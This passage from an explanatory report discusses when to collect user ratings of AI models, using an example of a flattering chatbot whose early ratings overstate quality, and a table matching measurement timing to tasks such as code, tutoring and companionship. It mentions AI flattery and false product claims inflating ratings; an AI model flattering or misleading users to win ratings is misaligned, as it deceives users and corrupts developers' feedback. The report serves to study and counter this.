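Developers therefore need fresh follow-ups after each update. In the example with the flattering chatbot, a developer who corrected the new version's predictions with follow-ups from the old version would still estimate a late average of 3.99. With follow-ups from the new version, the developer would find that the predictions were 0.44 too high and get the true average of 3.55. With 400 late ratings per version and the same standard deviation of 1.4, the fall of 0.30 between versions is about three standard errors, so the developer would detect it about 86% of the time.

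Such checks are difficult when a model is updated quickly. Cursor can train and release a new version of Composer in about five hours, so it could release more than 30 further versions before finishing a one-week follow-up on the first. A developer could keep one version unchanged for a small random group of users until the late ratings arrive. It could also limit how far each update moves from the last version with follow-ups, as the usual RLHF penalty limits drift from the starting model. Smaller updates make old predictions safer to use, but many of them can still add up to a large change. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and that even a few can show whether a surrogate still works.

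### Matching the timing to the task

The best time to ask for a rating depends on when a person can find out whether the answer was good. For some tasks the person can never find out, and the developer needs another kind of measurement.

Companionship is the hardest case. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which users were strongly attached to the AI. The AI's most common role was substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. Some users told the AI that nobody else understood them. Such a person may give high ratings at any time, in which case changing when the developer asks for them would not help.

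| Task | When to measure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | Within minutes, after someone has checked the answer against a source | Waiting does not help a user who never checks. | Evidence from Wen and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues that people miss errors; argument for the remedy |
| Code | At once, together with automatic tests, and again after bugs have had time to appear | A programmer can quickly tell whether a suggestion is useful, but many bugs appear late. | Limited evidence from Ziegler and colleagues for the early signal; argument for the later check |
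| Purchase | After the buyer has checked the product | A false claim can raise the rating until then. | Evidence from Liang and colleagues, with pretend purchases |
| Tutoring | In a test without AI after the practice | Students can do better in practice while learning less, and may not notice. | Evidence from the randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues |
| Personal advice | After the chat and again some weeks later, with a comparison group | Talking about a problem can feel bad at first, and regret may follow only after the person acts. | Evidence from Luettgau and colleagues that early effects fade; argument for the exact delay |
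| Companionship | Over months, by comparing randomly assigned groups and asking about their lives | Harm could build up without any single bad answer. | Mostly argument, because Zhao and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks |
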